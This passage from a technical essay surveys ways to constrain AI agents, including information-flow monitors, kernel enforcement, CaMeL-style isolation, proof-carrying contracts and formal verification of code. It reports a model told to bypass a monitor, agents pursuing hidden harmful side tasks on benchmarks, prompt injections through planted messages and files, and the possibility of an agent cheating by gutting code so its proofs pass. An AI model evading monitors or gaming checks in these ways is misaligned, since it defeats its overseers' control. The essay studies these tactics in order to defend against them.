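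(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

The monitor also keeps a label *T* for the agent's context, which covers everything the agent has read so far. Each action changes the labels in a fixed way:

| Action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| Read file *f* into the context | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ label(*f*) |
| Write to *f* from the context | label(*f*) becomes label(*f*) ⊔ *T* |
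| Copy *f* to *g* | label(*g*) becomes label(*f*) ⊔ the location label of *g*'s folder |
| Upload *f* to a host | None |

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company's server inventory, `servers.csv`, which is Sensitive, and a status report, `report.txt`, which is Public. A rule allows uploads to an outside site only if the file's label is Public. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Decision |
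|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands have the same text, so no rule based on the text alone could allow one and refuse the other. The copy leaves *T* unchanged because the inventory never enters the agent's context. If the agent had printed the inventory instead, *T* would have risen to Sensitive and stayed there for the rest of the session, because none of the 11 actions lowers it.

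If the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files, the label carries over to each copy and the same rule still blocks the upload. Rules that search a log of past events handle this less well. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can express such rules. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copies. With three ways to copy a file, covering up to three copies in a row takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and none of them catches a sequence of four. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied from a public template.

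### What Sistla and colleagues proved and what they tested

The policy language is embedded in Lean, and the prototype uses Lean to run the same definitions that the theorems describe. This avoids the gap between Cedar's Lean version and its Rust engine. For heavier use, Sistla and colleagues suggest a compiled engine in a language such as Rust, tested against the Lean version, but that engine would bring the gap back.

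They proved that some facts hold for every policy. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. These theorems cover sequences of abstract actions of any length.

One invariant is that if the agent's context starts without Secret data, no Secret data ever enters it. The main step of the proof is a short induction. Only reading a file or receiving network data changes *T*, and the policy allows these actions only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. If *T* was at most Sensitive before the action, the join of the two labels is too. The full theorem covers the data as well as the labels, and shows that nothing labelled Secret at the start reaches the context.

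All of this assumes that Isolate reports the right actions. Sistla and colleagues tested this but did not prove it. They generated random workflows of file operations and turned each into a list of abstract actions and a shell script that used randomly chosen system mechanisms. They then checked whether the monitor reached the same decision and the same labels for the list as for the actions that Isolate inferred from the running script.

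They also told a language model to try to bypass the system on ten tasks in a simple mock environment. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as they repaired the gaps in tracing. This is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain.

The trusted computing base is therefore much larger than that of a small verified dispatcher. It includes the operating system kernel, the tracing layer, the temporary file layer, the proxy, Isolate, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

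### Results on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and LinuxArena, a benchmark for software engineering in production environments. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, while in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they ran the classifier from Claude Code's automatic mode on the same runs, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

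| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Classifier, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Classifier, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Classifier, default rules | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Classifier, Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

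Tether blocked every attack, but the table includes only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a type Tether can model. Runs that used databases or background processes were out of scope. Tether can detect both and block them outright, but it can't follow data through them, and blocking all database access would stop many agents from doing their jobs.

The comparison also excluded attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes. If an agent may edit a source file, the operating system can't distinguish inserting a harmful line from fixing a bug. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require judging the content. A language model can attempt this, so the classifier may be more useful against these attacks than against those the comparison covered.

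False-alarm rates would probably be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files and 7 involved undeclared hosts, both of which a cautious operator might want to know about. The other 17 mostly came from commands such as a text search over the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

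### Enforcement inside the kernel

Tracing every system call from outside is slow. It noticeably slowed Tether's experiments, though Sistla and colleagues give no figure. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks inside the operating system's kernel instead. This added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads and up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel.

ActPlane also tracks labels across processes, files and network connections, but it applies its rules to each event as it occurs instead of staging a whole command. For example, it can stop any `git commit` unless the tests have passed. The rule applies even if the commit happens inside a script the agent wrote earlier, which a check on tool calls would miss. But the rule matches the program's name, so it would not cover a different program that did the same job.

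Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,361 rules, of which 83% concerned something the system could observe, including the contents of files. But nearly three quarters of the observable rules depended on the project or the current task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

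They propose letting the agent write such rules itself. A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't weaken the ones already there. A hostile agent could choose not to write any rules, so only the operator's rules protect against it.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) observes programs in an interpreter instead of in the operating system. It divides the work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and returns values such as a name or an address, but can't call tools.

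Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A planted message in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees it, but it might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments' labels and can block a message to an address from an untrusted source.

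*The LLMbda Calculus* reports new runs of CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through planted text. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking is sound. The interpreter tracks only the branch that runs, so it can miss a dependency that arises from the program's choice of branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, has the same limitation and leaves fixing it to future work.

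*The LLMbda Calculus* presents an alternative interpreter, written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer sees. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. It is consistent with Schneider because the interpreter's label rules are stricter than preventing leaks requires, so they also stop some harmless programs.

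An agent built on this interpreter completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file, and the file contained a malicious payment request. The agent's plan had explicitly marked the file's contents as trusted, which the language allows because some legitimate tasks are impossible otherwise. Once the contents are marked as trusted, labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

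### Making the agent supply the proof

A policy engine has to decide every request by itself, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate quickly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) removes this restriction by making the agent prove that each action is acceptable. A program called the Airlock specifies what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and performs the action only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety.

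In their main example, a travel agent's AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. For a call with input *i*, made when the AI can see information *v*, it must prove that

∀*s*: View(*s*) = *v* ∧ C(*s*) ⇒ (∃*s′*: D(*i*, *s*, *s′*)) ∧ (∀*s′*: D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⇒ C(*s′*)).

Here *s* ranges over the states in which the contract is active, C is the set of conditions in the contract, and D is a model of the tool that lists every state *s′* that might occur during the call. The formula means that if the contract's conditions hold now, they will hold throughout the call, regardless of what the tool does or what the AI can't see. The part with ∃ requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, since there would be no outcomes to check.

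Suppose the AI has already committed 900 euros. It can prove that booking a suitable hotel for 1,100 is acceptable, because the amount in a booking caps all charges, including fees. For 1,101 the statement is false, so no proof exists. The AI gets an error message and can look for a cheaper hotel.

For a budget like this, a simple test such as `spent + amount <= 2000` would work just as well. The method is more useful when a rule is hard to decide but easy to check with the right evidence. For instance, a contract might require that the traveller can always get home on the remaining money. The AI could find a route and present it, and the Airlock would only have to check that route.

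Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment for any agent, under four assumptions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The models cover everything the tools and their surroundings can do.
- The Airlock's own control step, which runs between the agent's calls, starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it in one.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

The assumption about the models seems the hardest to guarantee. If a hotel adds a charge that the model left out, the traveller may go over budget even if the AI's proof is correct. The world can also change while the AI is writing its proof, so the proof must remain valid for a stated number of control steps after the information it relies on was collected.

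### The cost of deciding late

Run-time checking may not reveal a problem until the agent is already at work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If an agent's plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only when the plan reaches the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

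CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a finite state machine, and a model checker searches every path for a violation. This also lets it enforce rules that Schneider's monitors can't, such as a requirement that every open ticket eventually gets closed. But it may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It leaves rules that depend on actual values to CaMeL's checks at run time.

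Holding back effects doesn't always help either. A program that contacts a bank may need the reply before it can continue, so Tether has to release the request before it has seen the rest of the command. Suppose a script sends a payment, records the new total in a file, and then does something the policy forbids. Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the payment, so the recorded total would be too low.

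False alarms may be the most serious practical drawback, because attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contains an attack and the monitor blocks 5% of harmless runs, it will stop about 50 harmless runs for every attack. Sistla and colleagues suggest asking the user in some of these cases instead of refusing. That would let more legitimate work continue, but a user who has approved 50 harmless requests may well approve the harmful one too.

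## What it takes to prove or refute a given constraint

If developers can settle a constraint before an agent starts work, nothing has to interrupt the agent later to enforce it. The effort this takes varies enormously. A solver can refute the faulty payment dispatcher in well under a second, while experts spent 20 person-years verifying one small operating system kernel. Developers therefore usually start with a method that takes little effort and move to a more demanding one only if the answer isn't good enough.

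A method can return "yes" (the constraint holds), "no" (the program can break it) or "unknown". How much we can conclude from each result depends on the method.

### Random testing

A fuzzer runs a program on many random inputs and reports crashes. It needs only a harness and some computer time, but it would never report the faulty dispatcher, which sends too much money without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. So even for random testing, someone has to state the constraint, for instance by making the harness crash when the total sent exceeds 100 dollars.

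The range from which a fuzzer picks random inputs also matters. Suppose each test makes two payments. If the fuzzer picks amounts between 0 and 200, about one test in eight breaks the limit. If it picks from all 32-bit numbers, fewer than one test in a quadrillion does, because the dispatcher refuses almost every amount. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new lines of code, but this helps little here, since one accepted payment and one refused payment already run every line of the dispatcher.

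One failed test is enough to refute a constraint, and anyone can rerun it. A passed test shows only that one input is harmless, though many passes together support a statistical claim. If a fraction *p* of random tests would fail, then *N* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 1/100,000 and *N* = 300,000 this is about 5%, so after 300,000 passes the true fraction is probably below 1/100,000. But that fraction applies only to inputs generated the way the fuzzer generates them. An AI may choose inputs very differently, and a hostile one needs to find only a single sequence that violates the constraint.

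### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking replaces the random inputs with unknowns and asks a solver to find values for them. Let *s*ᵢ be the total after *i* payments and *a*ᵢ the amount of payment *i*. To search all runs of up to *k* payments, the tool builds the formula

*s*₀ = 0 ∧ Step(*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*s*₁ > 100 ∨ … ∨ *s*ₖ > 100).

Step is a translation of the dispatcher's code into logic. For the faulty version, Step(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is

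(*a* ≤ 100 ∧ *s′* = *s* + *a*) ∨ (*a* > 100 ∧ *s′* = *s*).

With *k* = 1 the formula has no solution, because the only payment is at most 100. With *k* = 2 the solver might return *a*₁ = 60 and *a*₂ = 50, which total 110. The solver's search covers all amounts together, so it can find harmful ones however rare they are.

Every solution begins at *s*₀ = 0, so if the translation is right, a solution describes a run that the program can perform and that violates the constraint. If the formula has no solution, the constraint holds for every run of up to *k* payments. This fully proves the constraint if no run can be longer. For example, if the software ends every session after 20 calls and the limit applies per session, a search up to length 20 proves the constraint.

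The method returns "unknown" when the solver runs out of time or memory. *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) notes that for programs with loops, a small bound may miss real bugs, while a large one can exhaust the computer's memory. The researchers also tried to reduce the main human work, writing the harnesses. They had a language model take existing tests of Rust code and replace the constants with unknowns, so that a test that pays 60 and then 50 would become a check on paying any two amounts. The model produced 294 harnesses for nine codebases, taking 145 seconds each on average, and these exposed six memory-safety bugs. The automatic generator in Kani, the model checker they used, handled only 41% of the same cases.

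### One step from any permitted state

Often a solver needs to examine only a single step. Instead of starting at zero, the query starts from any state in which the constraint holds:

0 ≤ *spent* ≤ 100 ∧ Step(*spent*, *amount*, *spent′*) ∧ *spent′* > 100.

For the correct dispatcher, this formula has no solution. Since `spent` starts at 0, that completes the same induction as before and proves the constraint for runs of every length, even though the formula is shorter than the one for two payments.

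For the faulty dispatcher, the solver might return `spent = 60` and `amount = 50`. These values refute the constraint only if the program can reach a state with 60 spent, which the query didn't check. In this case, a first payment of 60 reaches that state, and a second payment of 50 takes the total to 110.

Some constraints, such as "every tool the agent calls is on the allowed list", don't depend on earlier calls. The developer can check these by querying a single step from an arbitrary state, without induction. The policy tools described earlier are fast partly because most of their queries are of this kind.

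The solver can also fail to answer. It handles sums and comparisons of whole numbers reliably, but no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers. A dispatcher that converts currencies by multiplying an amount by an exchange rate produces such formulas. The solver may still decide a particular formula. If it doesn't, the developer can sometimes help by fixing the exchange rates in advance, which reduces the products to simple arithmetic.

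### A failed proof that is not a refutation

The correct dispatcher described earlier keeps the remaining money in a second variable, `left`. It starts `left` at 100, pays only if `amount <= left`, and then moves the amount from `left` to `spent`. If a developer runs the one-step query on it, the solver may return `spent = 90`, `left = 50` and `amount = 50`, after which `spent` would be 140. A verifier would report the same error as for the faulty dispatcher, that a step may not preserve the constraint. But this program never reaches the state with 90 spent and 50 left. The failed proof is therefore an "unknown", and a developer who took it for a "no" would start repairing code that works.

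A bounded model checker can help tell the cases apart by searching for a run from the program's actual initial state to the suspicious state. If it finds one, that run refutes the constraint. If it finds none within its bound, the state may be unreachable, or reachable only by a longer run.

Looking further back from the bad state doesn't always show whether the constraint holds either. A technique called *k*-induction assumes that the constraint held for the last *k* steps instead of only the last one, which automatically excludes some unreachable states. It fails on this program for every *k*. An AI could keep requesting payments of 0, so the program could stay at 90 spent and 50 left for *k* steps without breaking the constraint, and then a payment of 50 would break it.

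The developer has to find out why the state can't occur and add the reason to the invariant. Excluding only the state with 90 spent and 50 left would achieve little, since the solver could next return 91 and 50. The general reason is that `spent + left` always equals 100 and `left` is never negative. This stronger invariant has to pass three checks:

- **It holds at the start.** 0 + 100 = 100, and 100 ≥ 0.
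- **Every step preserves it.** If `amount <= left`, the new sum is (`spent + amount`) + (`left − amount`), which is still 100, and `left − amount` is at least 0. If the dispatcher refuses, nothing changes.
- **It implies the constraint.** `spent` = 100 − `left`, which is at most 100 because `left` is at least 0.

Both parts are necessary. With only the sum, the solver could return a state with 110 spent and −10 left. With only the condition on `left`, it could again return the state with 90 spent and 50 left.

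A solver can do all three checks immediately, so the remaining work is finding the invariant, which some tools also automate. An algorithm called IC3 takes each bad state the solver returns, tries to show that the program can't reach it, and then looks for a simple fact that excludes many similar states. IC3 works well for hardware and for programs with a few numeric variables, but less well for programs with complicated data.

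People still supply the invariants for most programs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes the necessary annotations as a barrier to wider use, because they require knowledge of logic that most developers don't have. The Dafny team responded with dafny-annotator, a tool in which a language model proposes the missing annotations. This is a sensible use of an unreliable assistant, because the verifier rejects any invariant that fails its checks, so a bad guess wastes computing time but can't make a false constraint pass.

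### Interactive proof

Some constraints need an argument that a solver is unlikely to find by itself. Suppose the dispatcher keeps a log of payments instead of a total, and the rule is that the sum of the log never exceeds 100. The log can be any length, and the proof needs the fact that adding a payment *a* to the end of a log *L* raises its sum by exactly *a*:

sum(*L* followed by *a*) = sum(*L*) + *a*.

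This is obvious to a person, but it covers lists of every length, so it needs its own induction. For an empty log, both sides are *a*. For a log that starts with *x* and continues with *M*, the left side is *x* + sum(*M* followed by *a*). By the assumption about the shorter log *M*, that equals *x* + sum(*M*) + *a*, which is the right side. With this lemma, the rest of the proof is the same as before.

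In an interactive proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), a person writes the lemmas and directs the proof, and the assistant's kernel checks every step. This method can handle nearly any constraint that people can state precisely. The kernel can accept a proof that the program satisfies the constraint, or a proof that it doesn't, for example because a certain sequence of payments violates it. If the person gives up, we still don't know whether the program satisfies the constraint, because a better idea might have finished the proof.

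This freedom has historically taken a lot of work. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's article. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses it to explain why so few people verify software. Building the kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took about two person-years. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of code.

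These are the costs of proving much more than a single constraint. The seL4 proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract description of the whole kernel allows, and the payment limit would be a tiny part of such a description. Still, few companies would pay ten times as much for a proof about a program as for writing the program.

Language models have begun to change this. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written by a verification researcher when Claude Code was new, reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps on its own, somewhat to the researcher's surprise. But it still needed a human "project manager" to guide it.

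### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented a project with the company Theorem that removed most of the remaining human work. In *Pre-QED* (2026), Lim, Tu and colleagues, who are fuzzing researchers in Singapore, call the project OSS-Verify and describe how it works. They criticize its choice of specifications but accept that its proofs are correct.

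The project needed specifications for many libraries without asking anyone to write them. It took them from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, for which developers had already written harnesses. Each harness takes a string of bytes and uses it to call a library. The project then followed the same steps for each one:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash as soon as it accesses memory wrongly or does something the C language leaves undefined.
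2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new statement about the repaired program, and the agent proves that instead.

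Written as a formula, the theorem about a program *P* is

∀*x*, ω: |*x*| < 64 MB ⇒ run(*P*, *x*, ω) ends normally.

Here *x* is the input, and ω stands for everything the program can't control, such as where its data sits in memory and how the operating system responds to its requests. Letting ω take every modelled value is the same technique as havoc, applied to the operating system instead of an AI.

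The number of possible inputs below the 64 MB limit has more than 150 million digits. No computer could try them all, so the proofs have to use invariants for the loops that process the input. The theorem also requires the program to finish, which isn't a safety property. The standard way to prove that it finishes is to find a quantity that falls with every pass through a loop and can't fall forever, such as the number of bytes still to read.

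An agent allowed to repair the code could cheat by changing the program so that it does almost nothing and obviously can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised repairs, rewarded the agent for proving which inputs a repair affected, and recorded all repairs for people to audit.

The agent completed proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are much longer than the seL4 proof for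 the same amount of code, and they prove less about it. The few weeks are therefore not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, but the fall in human effort is still remarkable.

Attempts to prove the theorems also turned up hundreds of bugs, and Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues mention defects that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. An agent trying to prove a loop safe has to account for every length of input, including those that rarely occur.

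The project's results include all three kinds of answer. The proofs are a "yes" for the exact conditions in the theorem, and the bugs are a "no". Anthropic also published the specifications of programs for which it had no proof. Those programs are an "unknown", because they may contain bugs that the agent didn't find, or they may be correct but hard to verify.

Other parts of the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original, so a proof that they never crash also shows that no data gets lost. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. In a test on more than 1.7 million random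 programs, its results matched those of the ordinary Python interpreter 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

### Whether the same method would work for a dispatcher

To put the payment constraint into the form this project uses, a developer could write a harness that reads its input as a list of amounts, passes each one to `pay`, and crashes if the total sent ever exceeds 100. At eight bytes per amount, a 64 MB input covers about eight million payments. The theorem that this harness never crashes is then equivalent to the constraint for the compiled program and any AI that makes at most that many requests.

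But this theorem would be of a harder kind than most the agent proved. Lim and colleagues argue that the existing proofs succeeded largely because a fuzz harness makes a fixed sequence of calls to a newly started library, so the proof can follow that sequence from beginning to end. The payment harness makes calls in a loop, and `spent` carries over from one call to the next. The agent would have to find an invariant that holds in every state the library can reach, and show that each operation preserves it.

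That is easy for `spent`, even in machine code. In real libraries, the invariant has to describe linked structures in memory and which part of the program is responsible for each. Lim and colleagues wrote harnesses for 29 of the libraries that make calls in any legal order, and published them as open challenges instead of proving them. They expect an agent will need to recover some of the structure of the original source code, because a compiler discards much of what makes an invariant easy to state. An agent framework with queues, retries and a history is closer to these challenges than to a program that decodes one image and exits.

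The amount of computing a proof takes also remains a concern. Lim and colleagues' list of open problems includes the number of tokens each proof takes and the reuse of proofs when several programs share a library. At roughly ten tokens a line, writing out 600,000 lines once would take about six million tokens, before counting any failed attempts, although an agent could use fewer by producing repetitive parts of a proof with a script. Moon and Varshney's runs on the tiny PocketFlow framework used at most 3.4 million tokens. A company that changes its dispatcher every week has to redo at least part of the proof each time.

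It is clearer that large proofs now take less human effort. Two people, Andrews and Zhang (2026), published *Formalizing CPython*, for which agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean about the program that runs almost all Python code. That is three times as many lines as the original seL4 proof. By November they included 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and the work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The project still covered only 16% of the interpreter and its libraries.

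### Nobody reads the proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never deserve the trust that people place in mathematics. Mathematicians often publish proofs with mistakes, but they come to trust a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in other work, finding most of the serious mistakes in the process. The three argued that proofs about programs are so long, shallow and tedious that nobody wants to read or discuss them, so their mistakes go unnoticed.

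That description fits the new proofs. Reading 180 million lines of Rocq at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 25 working years.

A proof written for Rocq or Lean spells out each step in enough detail for the kernel, the program that checks proofs, to compare it with a short list of permitted rules. The kernel checks every step, however long the proof is. Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best things to ask a language model for, because it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. The kernel rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

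Mathematics has moved in this direction too. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer calculation that no person could check by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier settled the remaining doubts about such a proof in 2005 with about 60,000 lines of Rocq, which few people have read.

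This reply seems to me to answer nearly all of the main objection. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small program that is itself verified, but Lim and colleagues still count Rocq's checker in the trusted base, along with the compiler that built it and the operating system and hardware it runs on. Users also have to make sure that a proof adds no axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. Rocq can list them. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described now applies to the checker, because thousands of people use the same one for unrelated work and have many chances to notice if it accepts something false.

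People also still have to read what the theorem states. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026) verifies the code of the Signal messaging app's protocol. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of unproved specifications and definitions, which is a lot for people to read, but possible.

A machine-checked proof can also fail to explain anything. Anyone who reads the invariant `spent + left = 100` learns why the dispatcher is safe and what to preserve when changing it. A reader learns neither from the 600,000 lines of proof about one compiled program, so whoever changes that program next depends on an agent to find a new proof.

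### Choosing a method

Large projects can combine methods. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest, launched with AWS in November 2024, in which participants used several tools to verify parts of one library. The software between an AI and the world has a similar mix of easy and hard constraints. The table gives the method that settles each kind with the least effort, assuming the developer has already stated the constraint precisely.

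| Kind of constraint | Example | Cheapest adequate method | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule the program probably breaks | The total limit in the faulty dispatcher | Random testing, then bounded model checking | A harness that checks the rule |
| A rule about each call by itself | Every tool called is on the allowed list | SMT query on one step | Only the rule |
| A rule for sessions with a small maximum length | At most 100 dollars in a session of 20 calls | Bounded model checking up to that length | A harness and evidence that no session is longer |
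| A rule about history that is its own invariant | The total limit in the correct dispatcher | SMT query on one step, plus a check of the start | Only the rule |
| A rule about history that depends on several variables | The total limit when the program stores `left` | Induction with a stronger invariant | The invariant, unless a tool finds it |
| Absence of standard errors | No division by zero or access outside an array | Sound static analysis, if it raises few false alarms | Time to examine the alarms |
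| A rule about records of any length | The sum of the payment log is at most 100 | Interactive proof, or a verifier such as Dafny with lemmas | Lemmas, from an expert or a language model |
| A promise that something eventually happens | Every approved payment goes out | Model checking if the program has few states, otherwise interactive proof | A quantity that falls until the event happens, and assumptions about the outside world |

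## Whether the proof is about the code that runs

The proof that the payment dispatcher never overspends is about whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs instead store numbers in signed 32-bit variables, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In Java, and by default in optimised Rust programs, a larger result wraps around, meaning the machine subtracts 4,294,967,296 and continues with a negative number.

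Suppose such a dispatcher has already sent 60 dollars and the AI asks it to pay 2,147,483,647 more. The sum wraps to −2,147,483,589, which is below 100, so the guard passes and the dispatcher sends the money. If the AI repeats the request, the sum becomes 58 and the guard passes again, leaving `spent` at 58 after the dispatcher has sent more than four billion dollars.

The proof is still valid, but it describes a program that computes with whole numbers of any size, and the company deployed one whose integers can wrap. Python's integers grow as large as necessary, so the same lines would be safe there. In a 32-bit program, the developer can rewrite the guard as `amount <= 100 - spent`. As long as `spent` is between 0 and 100, the subtraction can't wrap, and no payment that passes the guard can make the total wrap either.

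A solver would find this fault immediately if the query declared both variables as 32-bit numbers. But whoever writes the mathematical model has to get this detail and many others right, and the proof checker never examines the deployed program.

### When an AI writes the mathematical model

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote such a model when it formalised the Claude Agent SDK. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a model of this kind may leave out an error path or assume that a callback never re-enters the code that called it.

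That assumption could hide a serious fault in a dispatcher. Suppose `pay` sends the money before it updates `spent`, and `send` runs a notification function that the developer supplied. If that function calls `pay` again, the guard checks the second payment against the old value of `spent` and can let the total pass 100. In a Lean version where `send` only returns, the total never passes 100, and the proof of this would be correct.

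Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells the expert help they say is missing, but they also cite evidence from others. One example is SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write TLA+ models of real systems. Its team asked Claude to model the part of the database etcd that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the general method etcd uses. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

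In another case, ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, stores votes in a map, so a server's new vote overwrites its old one. The generated model stored them in a set, which kept the old votes too. Across leading language models, the generated models scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on conformance to the code. Newer language models will probably score higher, but a developer can't tell from a good average whether a particular generated model is faithful to the code.

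An unfaithful model does little harm when the aim is to find bugs, because a programmer can try to reproduce each suspected bug in the real code. A successful proof leaves no suspected bug to reproduce, and for that case Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential testing as an easy check on any model that can run. Cedar's developers also use differential testing.

Like other random tests, it can miss a fault that few inputs trigger. With 60 dollars already spent, only 60 of the roughly two billion possible amounts make the sum wrap, so a generator that picked amounts uniformly at random would need about 36 million attempts on average to hit one. A generator that tries extreme values would find the fault quickly.

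### Translation by fixed rules

A more reliable approach is to have a conventional program translate the source code, using a fixed rule for each construct in the language. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a system that does this for Rust code used in cryptography. The tools Charon and Aeneas, or an alternative called Hax, convert the Rust into Lean. AI provers then try to show that the result meets a specification, and Lean's kernel checks their proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using Aeneas on the company's own cryptographic library. Each proof relates the Lean translation of the code to a formal version of the published standard.

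A faithful rule for 32-bit addition would make `spent + amount` produce the sum if it fits and an error if it doesn't. Anyone trying to prove the dispatcher correct would then have to show that the sum always fits, and would discover the fault when they couldn't.

Mistakes in the rules are also easier to deal with than mistakes by a language model. Tolmach and Klaus observe that developers can correct a faulty rule once for every program that uses it. Correcting one formal model that Claude wrote does not prevent mistakes in the next one it writes.

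The translator remains in the trusted base unless someone proves it correct, which is a large project. Language models are making such projects faster. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. The work took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days with Claude's help, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it.

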